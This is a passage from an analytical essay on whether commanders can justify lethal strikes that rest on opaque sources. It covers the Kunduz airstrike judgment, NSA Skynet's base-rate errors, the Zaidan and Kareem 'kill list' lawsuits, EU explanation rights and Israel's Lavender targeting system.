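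The Grand Chamber nevertheless found unanimously that Germany had not violated Article 2. Investigators knew from the start how the boys had died and that Klein had ordered the strike, so they mainly had to establish what he had believed. The soldiers' testimony about this matched the radio recordings and infrared images, which the authorities had secured at once. The captain confirmed the calls to the informant. The judges accepted that questioning the pilots or Hanan would have revealed nothing more about Klein's expectations. They would normally expect investigators to establish how many people had died and who they were, but they accepted that this had not been possible and would not have affected Klein's liability. They were also satisfied with the investigation's speed and independence and with the relatives' part in it.

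Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) called the court's finding of no violation unconvincing. ECCHR, a Berlin human rights organisation, was also disappointed, but in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021) it welcomed the confirmation that Germany had been obliged to investigate. The United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights and has not published its inquiry into the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

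The judgment requires little explanation of where a commander's belief came from. The prosecutor interviewed the captain, but the judgment's list of evidence includes no interview with the informant. The investigation could therefore establish that Klein had believed the report without establishing why the informant had made it. A commander who sincerely relied on an opaque model and had no particular reason to doubt it might satisfy a prosecutor in much the same way.

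### The reply that people are opaque too

Klein didn't know his source's name or reasons, and the courts accepted his reliance on him. Defenders of opaque systems can argue that if armies may act on the word of such a source, they shouldn't need to understand a model. In a 2019 paper, Zerilli and colleagues raised the more general worry that algorithmic and human decisions may be held to a double standard. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) replies that opaque decisions can threaten the autonomy of the people they affect, whether a machine or a person makes them, so a demand for transparency on this ground applies to both.

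Psychological research also supports the defenders. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would.

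In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. The participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features found only in the face they had rejected.

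Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2013, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped the participants recall in detail how they had chosen. For those choices, participants detected about 80 per cent of the swaps. Skilled questioning can therefore greatly improve people's accounts of their own reasons, but few commanders have a trained interviewer available during a night operation.

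All of these experiments concern how people explain their own choices, whereas the informant made a claim about a sandbank. "There are no civilians here" is true or false regardless of what he was thinking, and a second observer could have checked it. Most of the reasons Klein gave can also be checked. An investigator can look up the distance to the nearest village and the date of Ramadan without settling whether these facts influenced his decision. The findings therefore undermine explanations of why someone acted more than the reasons offered to justify the act.

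Nisbett and Wilson's findings bear on an investigation that depends on what the commander believed. They accepted that people can usually report what they think, even when they can't report what made them think it. Klein was therefore in a good position to say that he had believed the informant, as the radio recordings supported, but less able to say why. After a day of heavy fighting, he might have found a report of insurgents easier to believe than he would have a week earlier, without realizing it.

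### What a human source allows, and what a model could offer

Human sources still have some advantages. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) argues more generally that human decisions are opaque too, but that people have worked hard to understand how they go wrong and to build systems that deal with those errors. For example, armies grade their informants and courts cross-examine witnesses.

Unlike a model that only produces a score, a human source can answer questions nobody planned for. Klein made poor use of this advantage, because his seven follow-ups seem mostly to have asked for the same conclusion again. Asking "Can you see them yourself?" or "Who is carrying the fuel away?" might have exposed the mistake. Running a model again on the same data usually gives the same score, which confirms no more than the informant's eighth "no civilians" did. But engineers can test a model to answer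 questions that no person could answer reliably. For example, they could remove the van driver's visits to the warehouse from his phone records and see whether his score falls. A language model can reply in sentences, but its account of its own reasons may be as invented as the stocking shoppers' explanations were.

Motives are also easier to judge in a person. An informant may want money or revenge on a neighbour, and a handler who knows this can discount what he says about that neighbour. Klein did not know who the informant was, so he had to rely on the captain's view that the man was reliable. A model's equivalent of a motive is what its designers trained it to do and the examples they used. An army could record this more fully than it could ever know an informant's loyalties. But a flaw in a model can affect every name it scores, while a lying informant corrupts only his own reports.

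The prosecutor gave weight to the fact that Klein had worked with the same informant a few days earlier and found him reliable, which is very little evidence. A model could in principle have a far better track record, because engineers can test it on thousands of cases. But they need to know the right answers, which Kunduz shows can be hard to get in war. Ten minutes after the bombs fell, the only report from the ground came from the informant himself, who said he had been right. An army that scores its sources, human or AI, on reports like that will record its mistakes as successes.

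Finally, a person can testify later, unlike a model. In one respect, though, a model could be more useful to investigators. If the army has kept the inputs and the exact version, they can run it again and see what it produced that night, whereas an informant may forget, lie or disappear. But the philosopher Richard Moran argues that a person who tells you something takes responsibility for its being true, as well as supplying evidence. A model's output carries no such assurance unless somebody, such as the officer who certified the system, gives it. At Kunduz the informant's assurance was worth little, because he was anonymous and the criminal investigation did not question him. Klein took responsibility himself, telling the inquiry that the decision had been his alone.

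The reply that people are opaque too answers anyone who would trust every informant and no model, but it doesn't show that an opaque source is enough by itself. The NATO board objected that Klein relied on one source and on pictures that could not show who was on the sandbank. The same objection applies to a commander who has only a model's score of 0.91 for the van driver and drone video of a van outside a warehouse. In both cases the commander needs independent evidence of who the people are and what they are doing.

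## Two journalists who asked a US court why they were targets

Unlike Abdul Hanan, who went to court after an airstrike had killed his sons, the journalists Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem went to court because they believed the United States was trying to kill them. In March 2017 they sued President Trump, the CIA, the Department of Defense and several other agencies over what they called the "Kill List". The Congressional Research Service explains in *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion on "Kill List"* that this is a colloquial name for the people the government considers proper subjects of targeted killing or capture. Both men said that they had nothing to do with terrorism and had never had a chance to answer the accusation, and neither ever found out whether he was on the list.

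### What each man could show

Zaidan, a Syrian and Pakistani citizen, was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once and had received several of his taped messages. His evidence was a slide from an NSA presentation that The Intercept (2015) published in May 2015. The presentation was about Skynet, the programme that scored mobile phones in Pakistan. The slide showed Zaidan's photograph and a terrorist watch-list number, and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera.

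He denied both memberships. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he pointed out that he had published his interviews and that US officials could have questioned him in Islamabad at any time. He was also afraid: "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you."

The label may not have come from Skynet. Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so The Intercept inferred that the government had a file on him before the model scored his phone. The presentation contains no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it.

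Kareem, an American citizen, reported from rebel-held Syria. He had no document, but he had survived five explosions in three months. *Zaidan v. Trump*, the 2018 opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, summarises his account. In June 2016 two strikes hit his news organisation's office while he was inside. Another hit the spot where he had been setting up an interview, just after he climbed a nearby hill to look at some ruined houses. A missile destroyed a vehicle he had been travelling in and overturned the one he was sitting in. In August a blast a few yards from his car wounded everyone inside with shrapnel.

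### How Skynet scored phones

The NSA was looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. According to the NSA presentation *SKYNET* (2012), its engineers started from a few phones they attributed to such couriers and searched for others that "behave similarly". They searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each phone they calculated 80 features, including how many different cell towers it had used.

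The most successful model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of towers. The program builds each tree from a random part of the data and averages their results to get a score.

The engineers had only seven examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. They trained the model on six, tested whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and repeated this for each of the seven. When they set the threshold so that the model missed half of the couriers' phones, it flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones, whose users they assumed were all innocent.

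To get more examples, they searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these phones to the training data, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

### The base-rate arithmetic

At a false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent, the model wrongly flags 8 of every 100,000 innocent people's phones. Across 55 million phones, that is 4,400 false alarms. If each phone belongs to a different person, the model wrongly marks 4,400 people as likely couriers.

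Whether a flag is good evidence depends on how many real couriers there are. If C is the number of couriers' phones among the 55 million, and the model finds half of them, the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers is

0.5 × C ÷ (0.5 × C + 0.00008 × (55,000,000 − C))

The slides give no estimate of C, but a few invented values show how much it matters:

| Couriers' phones in the data | Couriers' phones flagged | Other phones flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
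|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | about 4,400 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 4,400 | 10% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 | about 4,400 | 50% |

So a flag would be more likely right than wrong only if more than about 8,800 phones in Pakistan belonged to couriers, which seems implausible for a group serving al-Qaeda's senior leaders. If there were 100 couriers, about 99 in 100 flagged people would not be couriers. An officer who heard only that the model "has a false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent" could easily conclude that a flagged person was almost certainly a courier.

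Press reports gave larger numbers. In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, Grothoff and Porup (2016) correctly calculated 99,000 for the earlier model by multiplying its rate of 0.18 per cent by 55 million. They gave 15,000 for the improved model, but they applied its rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of to the phones in the data.

The rate of 0.008 per cent is uncertain. The miss rate of half was based on only seven phones, so one more hit or miss would have changed it considerably. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has testified before war crimes tribunals, told Grothoff and Porup that there were too few known terrorists to train or test a model properly. He also warned that testing a model on the records used to train it makes it look far more accurate than it is. The slides show that the engineers partly avoided this second problem by holding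 back each courier's phone before testing on it. But Grothoff and Porup add that the seven came from a single connected cluster. Finding one member of a group from the other six is weak evidence that the model would find couriers who had never met them.

The engineers thought they were on the right track because the NSA already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, when a random 500 would have included fewer than one. This shows that the model picked up something the agency cared about. But being under surveillance doesn't prove guilt, so if the agency had suspected an innocent person, repeating that mistake counted as a success for the model. The presentation's findings include Zaidan, whose phone had the highest score of all those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore.

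That score was accurate in one sense. Zaidan travelled and made calls like a courier because his work took him to the people couriers visit, but this resemblance did not make him a member of al-Qaeda.

George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, argued in the model's favour that if analysts apply it only to people already close to known suspects, more of those people will be couriers and a smaller share of its flags will be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 such people were couriers, the model would flag 50 of them and about one other person at the published rates. But the NSA measured the false-alarm rate on random Pakistanis, most of whom never go near al-Qaeda. Reporters, relatives and drivers who deal with suspects probably look much more like couriers, so the rate among them would probably be higher. Even a very accurate model would leave open whether a probability can justify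 killing an individual, which the Lavender system in Gaza made a practical question.

### What nobody outside the government knows

Nadibaidze and colleagues report that Skynet's scores informed drone strikes, but the two published presentations do not mention strikes. The NSA engineers called their results preliminary. A second presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), lists courier models as one of many tools, including searches for people who often swap SIM cards or switch their phones off. One of its slides calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise travel reports.

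There is also a practical reason to doubt that a high score led directly to a strike. A courier is valuable alive because he may lead to the people he works for, as bin Laden's courier led the CIA to him.

Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what people say. His statement confirms that phone data contributed to strikes, but not that this model did. Despite their headline, Grothoff and Porup acknowledge that they do not know what happened to people after the model flagged them.

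### What the courts allowed and refused

In the first ruling, in June 2018, Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims because he lacked standing, the requirement that a person who sues must plausibly show an actual or imminent injury. She accepted for the purposes of the motion that his name was on a Skynet list. But he had not identified anyone on that list whom the United States had attacked, so she found it speculative to infer that he was also on the Kill List. Zaidan did not appeal.

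Kareem got further because Collyer thought it plausible that at least one of the five strikes was American and aimed at him. He only had to show that this explanation was plausible, not that it was the most likely one.

Collyer still refused to decide three of Kareem's six claims, in which he argued that the decision to target him was arbitrary or broke various laws. Deciding them would have required her to judge the merits of a military decision, which US courts treat as a political question. Kareem had relied on a 2013 presidential guidance document that sets out how officials nominate and approve targets. Collyer found that it lists steps for officials to follow but contains no test that a person must meet before officials may approve killing him, so a court had no test to apply to Kareem's case.

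She let his three constitutional claims proceed, including the claim that the government owed him notice and a chance to respond. The Supreme Court had already held that when the military detains a US citizen as an enemy fighter, the government must tell him the factual basis for that classification and give him a fair chance to rebut it. Collyer saw no reason to ignore a citizen who wanted to correct the government's information before it could kill him. Her reasoning depended heavily on his citizenship, so it would have offered little to Zaidan or to most people whom US drones have targeted.

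The two sides then spent two months trying to settle. According to a footnote in the District Court's 2019 opinion in *Kareem v. Haspel*, the government offered to read a written submission from Kareem and consider whether it had targeted him or might do so. He declined and asked to see the government's information so that he could rebut it. He could not explain a particular meeting, phone call or journey unless someone told him which one had aroused suspicion.

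In January 2019 the government invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold information from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. It argued that a person who learned he was a target could change his behaviour to escape, and might also work out how the government had watched him. Collyer privately read classified statements from the acting defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. In September 2019 she dismissed the case, holding that the privilege is absolute once the government has properly established it, however important the right at stake.

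Kareem had proposed that lawyers with security clearance examine the material under the rules for classified evidence in criminal trials. Collyer replied that those rules protect defendants, and that he was a plaintiff. If the United States had prosecuted him for terrorism, it would have had to disclose any secret evidence material to his defence, with protections, or drop the charges. Kareem was suing because he feared a missile strike, so he had no such right.

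In January 2021 a three-judge appeal panel held that Kareem had lacked standing from the start. In *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Syrian and Russian forces were also bombing the area, and that the Syrian government had often targeted journalists. The complaint identified one missile as a Hellfire, a type that American drones carry, but Kareem's lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain. Other people were also present at each strike. The panel therefore set aside Collyer's ruling on state secrets without deciding whether it was correct, and ordered her court to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in November 2021, as Reprieve reports in *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021).

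Henderson was right that the evidence was thin, because surviving several explosions in a war zone does not show who caused them. But a person in Kareem's position can hardly get better evidence, since the government holds it. The court lets plaintiffs rely on "information and belief" when the other side controls the facts, provided they give some facts in support. Kareem could describe the explosions, but he needed facts showing that he was on a target list. Zaidan had a leaked document connecting him to a US programme, but no sign that anyone had attacked him.

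### Secret reasons and missing reasons

Kareem's lawsuit could not show whether the government had a detailed file on him, only a suspicious pattern in his phone records, or no interest in killing him at all, because the government would have stayed silent in all three cases.

A target cannot tell whether a government is withholding its reasons or is unable to explain them. Abiri (2026) notes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that deliberate withholding and the complexity of models have similar effects on the people concerned. But a government that knows its reasons can at least partly remedy the secrecy by showing the file to someone it trusts, such as a judge. This doesn't help much if the file contains only a score that nobody can explain.

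Skynet was secret, but it is less clear how opaque it was. An engineer can follow a single decision tree, but explaining why hundreds of trees together gave Zaidan a high score is much harder. Analysts could at least read his travel record and compare it with the couriers'. The slides do not show whether anyone did so before presenting him as a finding.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has written about both problems. Her 2020 article *Secret Reason-Giving* argues that reasons can improve government decisions even when the public never sees them. An official who has to write out a justification for a colleague, a congressional committee or a closed court may notice that it is weak, and the reader can object to it. Her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* describes what happens when agencies that already work in secret adopt AI systems that their own officials may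 not understand. As Abiri notes, Deeks also argued in 2019 that judges should sometimes demand explanations of algorithmic decisions, because they can't review the decisions properly without them.

### Could a closed court stand in for the target?

The United States already has a special court that hears the government's secret reasons for requesting intelligence surveillance. In 2010 Judge John Bates dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American member of al-Qaeda. In his ruling, Bates asked why the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap a citizen abroad but claimed that no judge could examine its decision to kill one. An American drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi the following year.

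Collyer's private reading of the classified statements was not a review of this kind, because she had to decide whether disclosure would endanger national security, and the law did not require her to examine the underlying evidence. A judge can correctly find that a file is secret without considering whether it contains a good reason to kill someone.

A closed court with a broader task could require evidence about what the person had done and reject a file that contained only a score. It could also ask whether an innocent explanation fitted the same evidence. The slide about Zaidan recorded that he worked for Al Jazeera, so a sceptical inspector could have asked, without meeting him, whether reporting accounted for his journeys.

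But an inspector can only test explanations that someone thinks of. The van driver in the invented case could explain why he stopped at a particular house on Tuesday, but a judge in a closed hearing would not hear from him. A lawyer with security clearance could argue the driver's side, but would also have to guess why he stopped unless the lawyer could ask him.

The government's worry about warning its targets is serious. A real courier who learned that his travel pattern had given him away would change it, and the disclosure would harm the people he later helped to attack. Nagel's test of whether a killing could be justified to the person killed requires a justification that he could not fairly dismiss, but it doesn't require anyone to warn him. An independent reviewer can help to establish that such a justification exists. I therefore think closed review is an acceptable substitute for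 telling the target before a strike, when telling him would defeat the strike's purpose, provided the reviewer sees the evidence itself and can stop the attack. After the strike, the target can no longer escape, so the government has a much weaker case for telling his family nothing, although it may still need to protect an informant.

### The right to an explanation in European civilian law

People have stronger rights when a computer assesses their credit. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment had found the customer too great a risk. EU data protection law already gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company that made the assessment must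 describe, in terms the customer can understand, how it actually used the customer's data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be.

The equivalent for Zaidan would have been to learn how far his score would have fallen without his trips between Peshawar and Lahore. He could then have explained the trips.

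The court also ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court. In this closed review, the regulator or court weighs the customer's interest against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. Under the state-secrets privilege, by contrast, once Collyer had accepted that disclosure was dangerous, she could not weigh Kareem's interest in staying alive against the government's interest in secrecy.

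Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation. When a decision rests on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and significantly harms a person's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can require whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human made the final decision, as in most of the targeting cases. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest, which would also delay much of the article's practical effect.

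None of this helps a person an army has marked for attack. Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason given in the preamble is that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That law requires attackers to verify their targets but gives the targets no right to ask why an army chose them.

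## Lavender in Gaza: a score offered as the reason

An Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing in the first weeks of Israel's war in Gaza, mainly to check that the person was male. The names came from Lavender, a system that reportedly scored Gaza residents by how likely they were to be militants. The Israeli military denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist and says its analysts examine every target independently. The reasons a commander could truthfully give for killing a particular man depend heavily on which account is right.

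### What the officers described

Six intelligence officers spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The article reports that the army built Lavender to mark every suspected member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, however junior. The system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often could raise the rating. At one point the system had marked about 37,000 people.

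About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind each name or finding out why the system had chosen it. They still confirmed that the target was a man, because the military wings have no women and any woman on the list had to be a mistake. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force usually bombed him there at night.

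Some people were especially likely to be listed by mistake. Abraham's sources mentioned police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. One source was troubled that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. Hamas governed Gaza, so a rescue worker on its payroll was affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, the 90 per cent figure overstates the share of marked people who were lawful targets.

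Human Rights Watch (2024) found further evidence in a presentation and a book by Israeli officers. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that Israel had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers give a program the records of suspected militants and of many people whose status they don't know. The program looks for people in the second group who resemble those in the first. This is convenient in a place like Gaza because it requires no list of confirmed civilians. But without such a list, engineers can't easily measure how often the program marks innocent people, so their estimate depends heavily on how carefully someone checks a sample by hand.

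Officers also choose the threshold above which a rating makes someone a target. A man rated 70 is not a target when the threshold is 75, but he becomes one if an officer who needs more names lowers it to 65, even though nothing about him has changed. The army's demand for targets does not meet Nagel's test, which requires a fact about the person attacked.

Demand for targets was high. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Officers might have wanted a lower threshold to meet this demand, though these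 totals don't show how many targets came from Lavender.

### What the military says

The Israeli military told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated 19 October 2026) gives a fuller account. A trained analyst identifies each target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian advice and the harm the particular strike is likely to cause. The analyst may not identify someone as a target only because he is in the Lavender database.

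If this is what happened in practice, Lavender poses a much smaller problem, because an analyst can look up which report put a man in a database and a commander can cite that report. But the longer account is narrower than the original denial. It says that the tools do not select targets on their own, without repeating the claim that the military has no AI that predicts who is a terrorist.

### What has emerged since

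In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* opened at the Venice film festival. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for the civilians an attack is expected to kill. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’*, the directors say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. According to Time Out, one of the men designed the Lavender algorithm to detect Hamas operatives through their phones. The National (2026) reports that an interviewee who helped develop Lavender admitted having been "uncomfortable". Together with the Unit 8200 presentation, this testimony makes it very likely that Israel had a predictive model and that "database" is at best an incomplete description of it.

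It is harder to establish how much people checked Lavender's output. A military official told i24NEWS (2026) that targeting has seven stages, and that everyone in the NAZA documentary worked in the first and had no access to the later ones. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, objects that intelligence officers do not order strikes, and that planners, commanders and lawyers review their work. Zlochin notes that the Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the participants also included people involved in operations and final authorisation.

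Even if the military is right about where the interviewees worked, the later stages might not have caught a mistaken identification. In those stages, the military decides whether to strike, with which weapon, when, and at what risk to bystanders. By the military's account, the analyst determines whether a man is a fighter. If the analyst spends 20 seconds on this and everyone else accepts the result, the strike can pass through six more stages without anyone checking again who he is.

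Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military has also denied ignoring the outcomes of strikes. The military has not published figures on how many of the people it killed after Lavender marked them were fighters.

The two accounts that Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) contrasts may be partly compatible. The IDF describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in the early weeks of the war, and soldiers under pressure often depart from written procedure. But the officers also said the army had approved the shortcut, which would mean it had suspended its own rule. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully assess such claims without access to the IDF's systems. Most objections to killing on the basis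 of a score would apply to the kind of strike Abraham's sources described, but not to one that followed the IDF's written procedure.

### What a second check changes

The officers' figures can illustrate what different checks achieve. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 marked people were marked wrongly, the list contains 3,700 people who are not militants and 33,300 who are. Unlike Skynet's false-alarm rate, this 10 per cent is already a share of the people marked, so it needs no correction for base rates. The calculation is only an illustration, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

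Suppose for simplicity that everyone on the list is a man, so checking their sex removes nobody. Now suppose that analysts consult a second source, independent of the first, which rejects half of the wrongly marked men and confirms 95 per cent of the rightly marked ones. The table also includes a source that seems separate but draws on the same phone records, and so confirms 95 per cent of both groups.

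| Check | Wrongly marked men left | Rightly marked men left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 33,300 | 10% |
| Confirm that the target is male | 3,700 | 33,300 | 10% |
| Second source using the same records | 3,515 | 31,635 | 10% |
| Independent second source | 1,850 | 31,635 | 5.5% |

Before any check, the odds that a marked man is a militant are 9 to 1. A check multiplies these odds by the rate at which it confirms militants, divided by the rate at which it confirms everyone else. For the independent source, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, so the odds rise to about 17 to 1. The sex check confirms militants and other men at the same rate, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them at 9 to 1.

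Checking the list against the independent source spares 1,850 men who were on it by mistake. The army also gives up 1,665 militants, at least until it finds better evidence about them. Another 1,850 wrongly marked men stay on the list, so a check of this quality is still far from making mistakes rare.

A lower error rate does not by itself give the commander a reason. Engineers might also lower it to 5.5 per cent by retraining the model, but the commander could still cite only a score. Adding a second opaque model might work equally well, but the commander would then have only two scores. The independent source supplies a reason only if it reports something about the man that bears on whether he is a fighter. In the invented case of the van driver, it might be an intercepted call in which a militia officer tells him where to take the rockets and he agrees. An investigator can listen to the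 recording, and the driver's family, who could not dispute a bare score, can say that the voice isn't his.

### When a commander can adopt a recommendation

The commander can rely on an analyst to listen to the call, much as a surgeon relies on a radiologist, and can adopt the analyst's reason. But between the model's recommendation and the strike, someone must examine evidence about the man, form a view of what he was doing, and have the time and authority to reject the recommendation. The commander must also be able to find out what that view was based on. One of Abraham's sources said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp".

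One way to test whether a commander has a reason for a strike is to take the score out of the target folder and read what remains. If the folder still contains evidence such as an intercepted call, the commander has a reason, and the score only led the analyst to it. If it contains only a name and a note that the target is male, the commander is passing on the system's recommendation, even though the commander signed the order.

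The test is less clear when the other evidence is too weak to justify an attack by itself. Suppose a neighbour reports that armed men visit the driver's house. The report might not be enough alone, since the men could be visiting a brother, but it might be enough together with a high score. The commander can then give a reason that partly depends on the score, if the army knows how often such scores are right and whether they already take the visits into account. Tools that break a score into parts are meant to reveal such double counting.

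### Can statistics count against an individual?

A defender of Lavender could say that a 90 per cent chance of being a militant is itself a reason to attack someone. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about a similar claim in court cases. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) discusses a case in which a taxi forces a driver off the road at night. One company operates six in ten of the town's taxis. On the balance of probabilities that company is responsible, but most people think a court shouldn't make it pay on this evidence alone.

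Thomson explains this in terms of causation. If a witness says the taxi was red, its being red would help explain why the witness says so. The company's share of the market has no such connection with the accident. A court that relied on it might reach the right verdict, but only by luck. Thomson therefore requires individualised evidence, meaning evidence with an appropriate causal connection to what this particular person or company did.

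Later writers explain the difference in other ways. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, ask whether the evidence would have been different if the accusation had been false. A witness would probably not have reported a red taxi if the taxi had been green, but the red company's market share would have been the same. Martin Smith (2018), in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, points out that when a witness turns out to be wrong, people look for an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. When someone with a 90 per cent chance of guilt turns out to be innocent, no such explanation is needed, because one in ten people with that chance of guilt would be expected to be innocent.

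Lavender bases a man's score on his own phone and contacts, so the score is not a pure group frequency like the red company's market share. Some of these data may be individualised in Thomson's sense. If a man is in a chat group because his commander added him, his membership of the militia has caused the evidence. But if the group belongs to his extended family and one cousin is a militant, he would be in it whether or not he belonged to the militia. Likewise, he may have changed phones to avoid surveillance or because a bomb destroyed the old one.

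Opacity therefore matters even to someone who accepts Thomson's distinction and thinks that a score can provide individualised evidence. A commander who can't find out whether the chat group or the phone produced the score can't tell whether the evidence behind it is individualised. The army's records may contain individualised evidence about the man that no one has identified.

The average error rate can also be badly misleading about one man. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of the 37,000 marked men are policemen, and that 1,600 of these were marked wrongly. If the overall error rate is 10 per cent, the other 35,000 include 2,100 mistakes, so the error rate is 80 per cent for policemen and 6 per cent for everyone else. A commander who says that a marked policeman is 90 per cent likely to be a militant is using the average for all marked men, when the figure for policemen is 20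 per cent. Anyone who read the man's file could correct this, but Abraham's sources said that officers did not have to read it.

### The reply that all evidence is probabilistic

Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), rejects a sharp line between statistical and individualised evidence. Witnesses are also sometimes wrong, and people trust them because they have learned roughly how often witnesses are right. If a score is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and informants are wrong in 30 per cent, an army that insists on informants will kill more innocent people, even though its evidence is individualised.

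This is a strong objection to preferring individualised evidence whatever its quality. A civilian in Gaza has good reason to want the army to use the method that makes the fewest mistakes. But the army rarely has to choose between the score and individualised evidence. It can use the score to find people worth investigating and then look for evidence about each one, which in the worked example lowers the share of mistakes from 10 to 5.5 per cent. The army was able to do such checks, because the 90 per cent estimate came from staff who had investigated several hundred people by hand.

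The army may not have been able to investigate everyone fast enough. Common Dreams reports that one officer told Abraham that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target", and that investigating a suspected junior militant was not worth the manpower. Checking 37,000 people for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. A serious investigation might take much longer. But the army didn't have to check the whole list before attacking anyone, and could have started with the people who posed the greatest threat.

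### How much risk war allows

Some mistakes that a criminal court would not accept are tolerated in war, because soldiers often have to fire before they are certain. An army that always waited for proof would leave its own people exposed. Still, philosophers and lawyers who study killing under uncertainty do not conclude that a fairly high probability is always enough to justify killing.

Adil Haque, in *Law and Morality at War* (2017), argues that soldiers should presume that people are civilians when in doubt, and should take some risks themselves to avoid killing civilians by mistake. Additional Protocol I contains the same presumption. Human Rights Watch objects that Lavender reverses the presumption by treating a whole population as potential suspects. But an army can search a whole population for suspects and still treat everyone as a civilian until it has good evidence otherwise. It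 abandons the presumption when it stops treating someone as a civilian because of a score alone, as the officers said happened.

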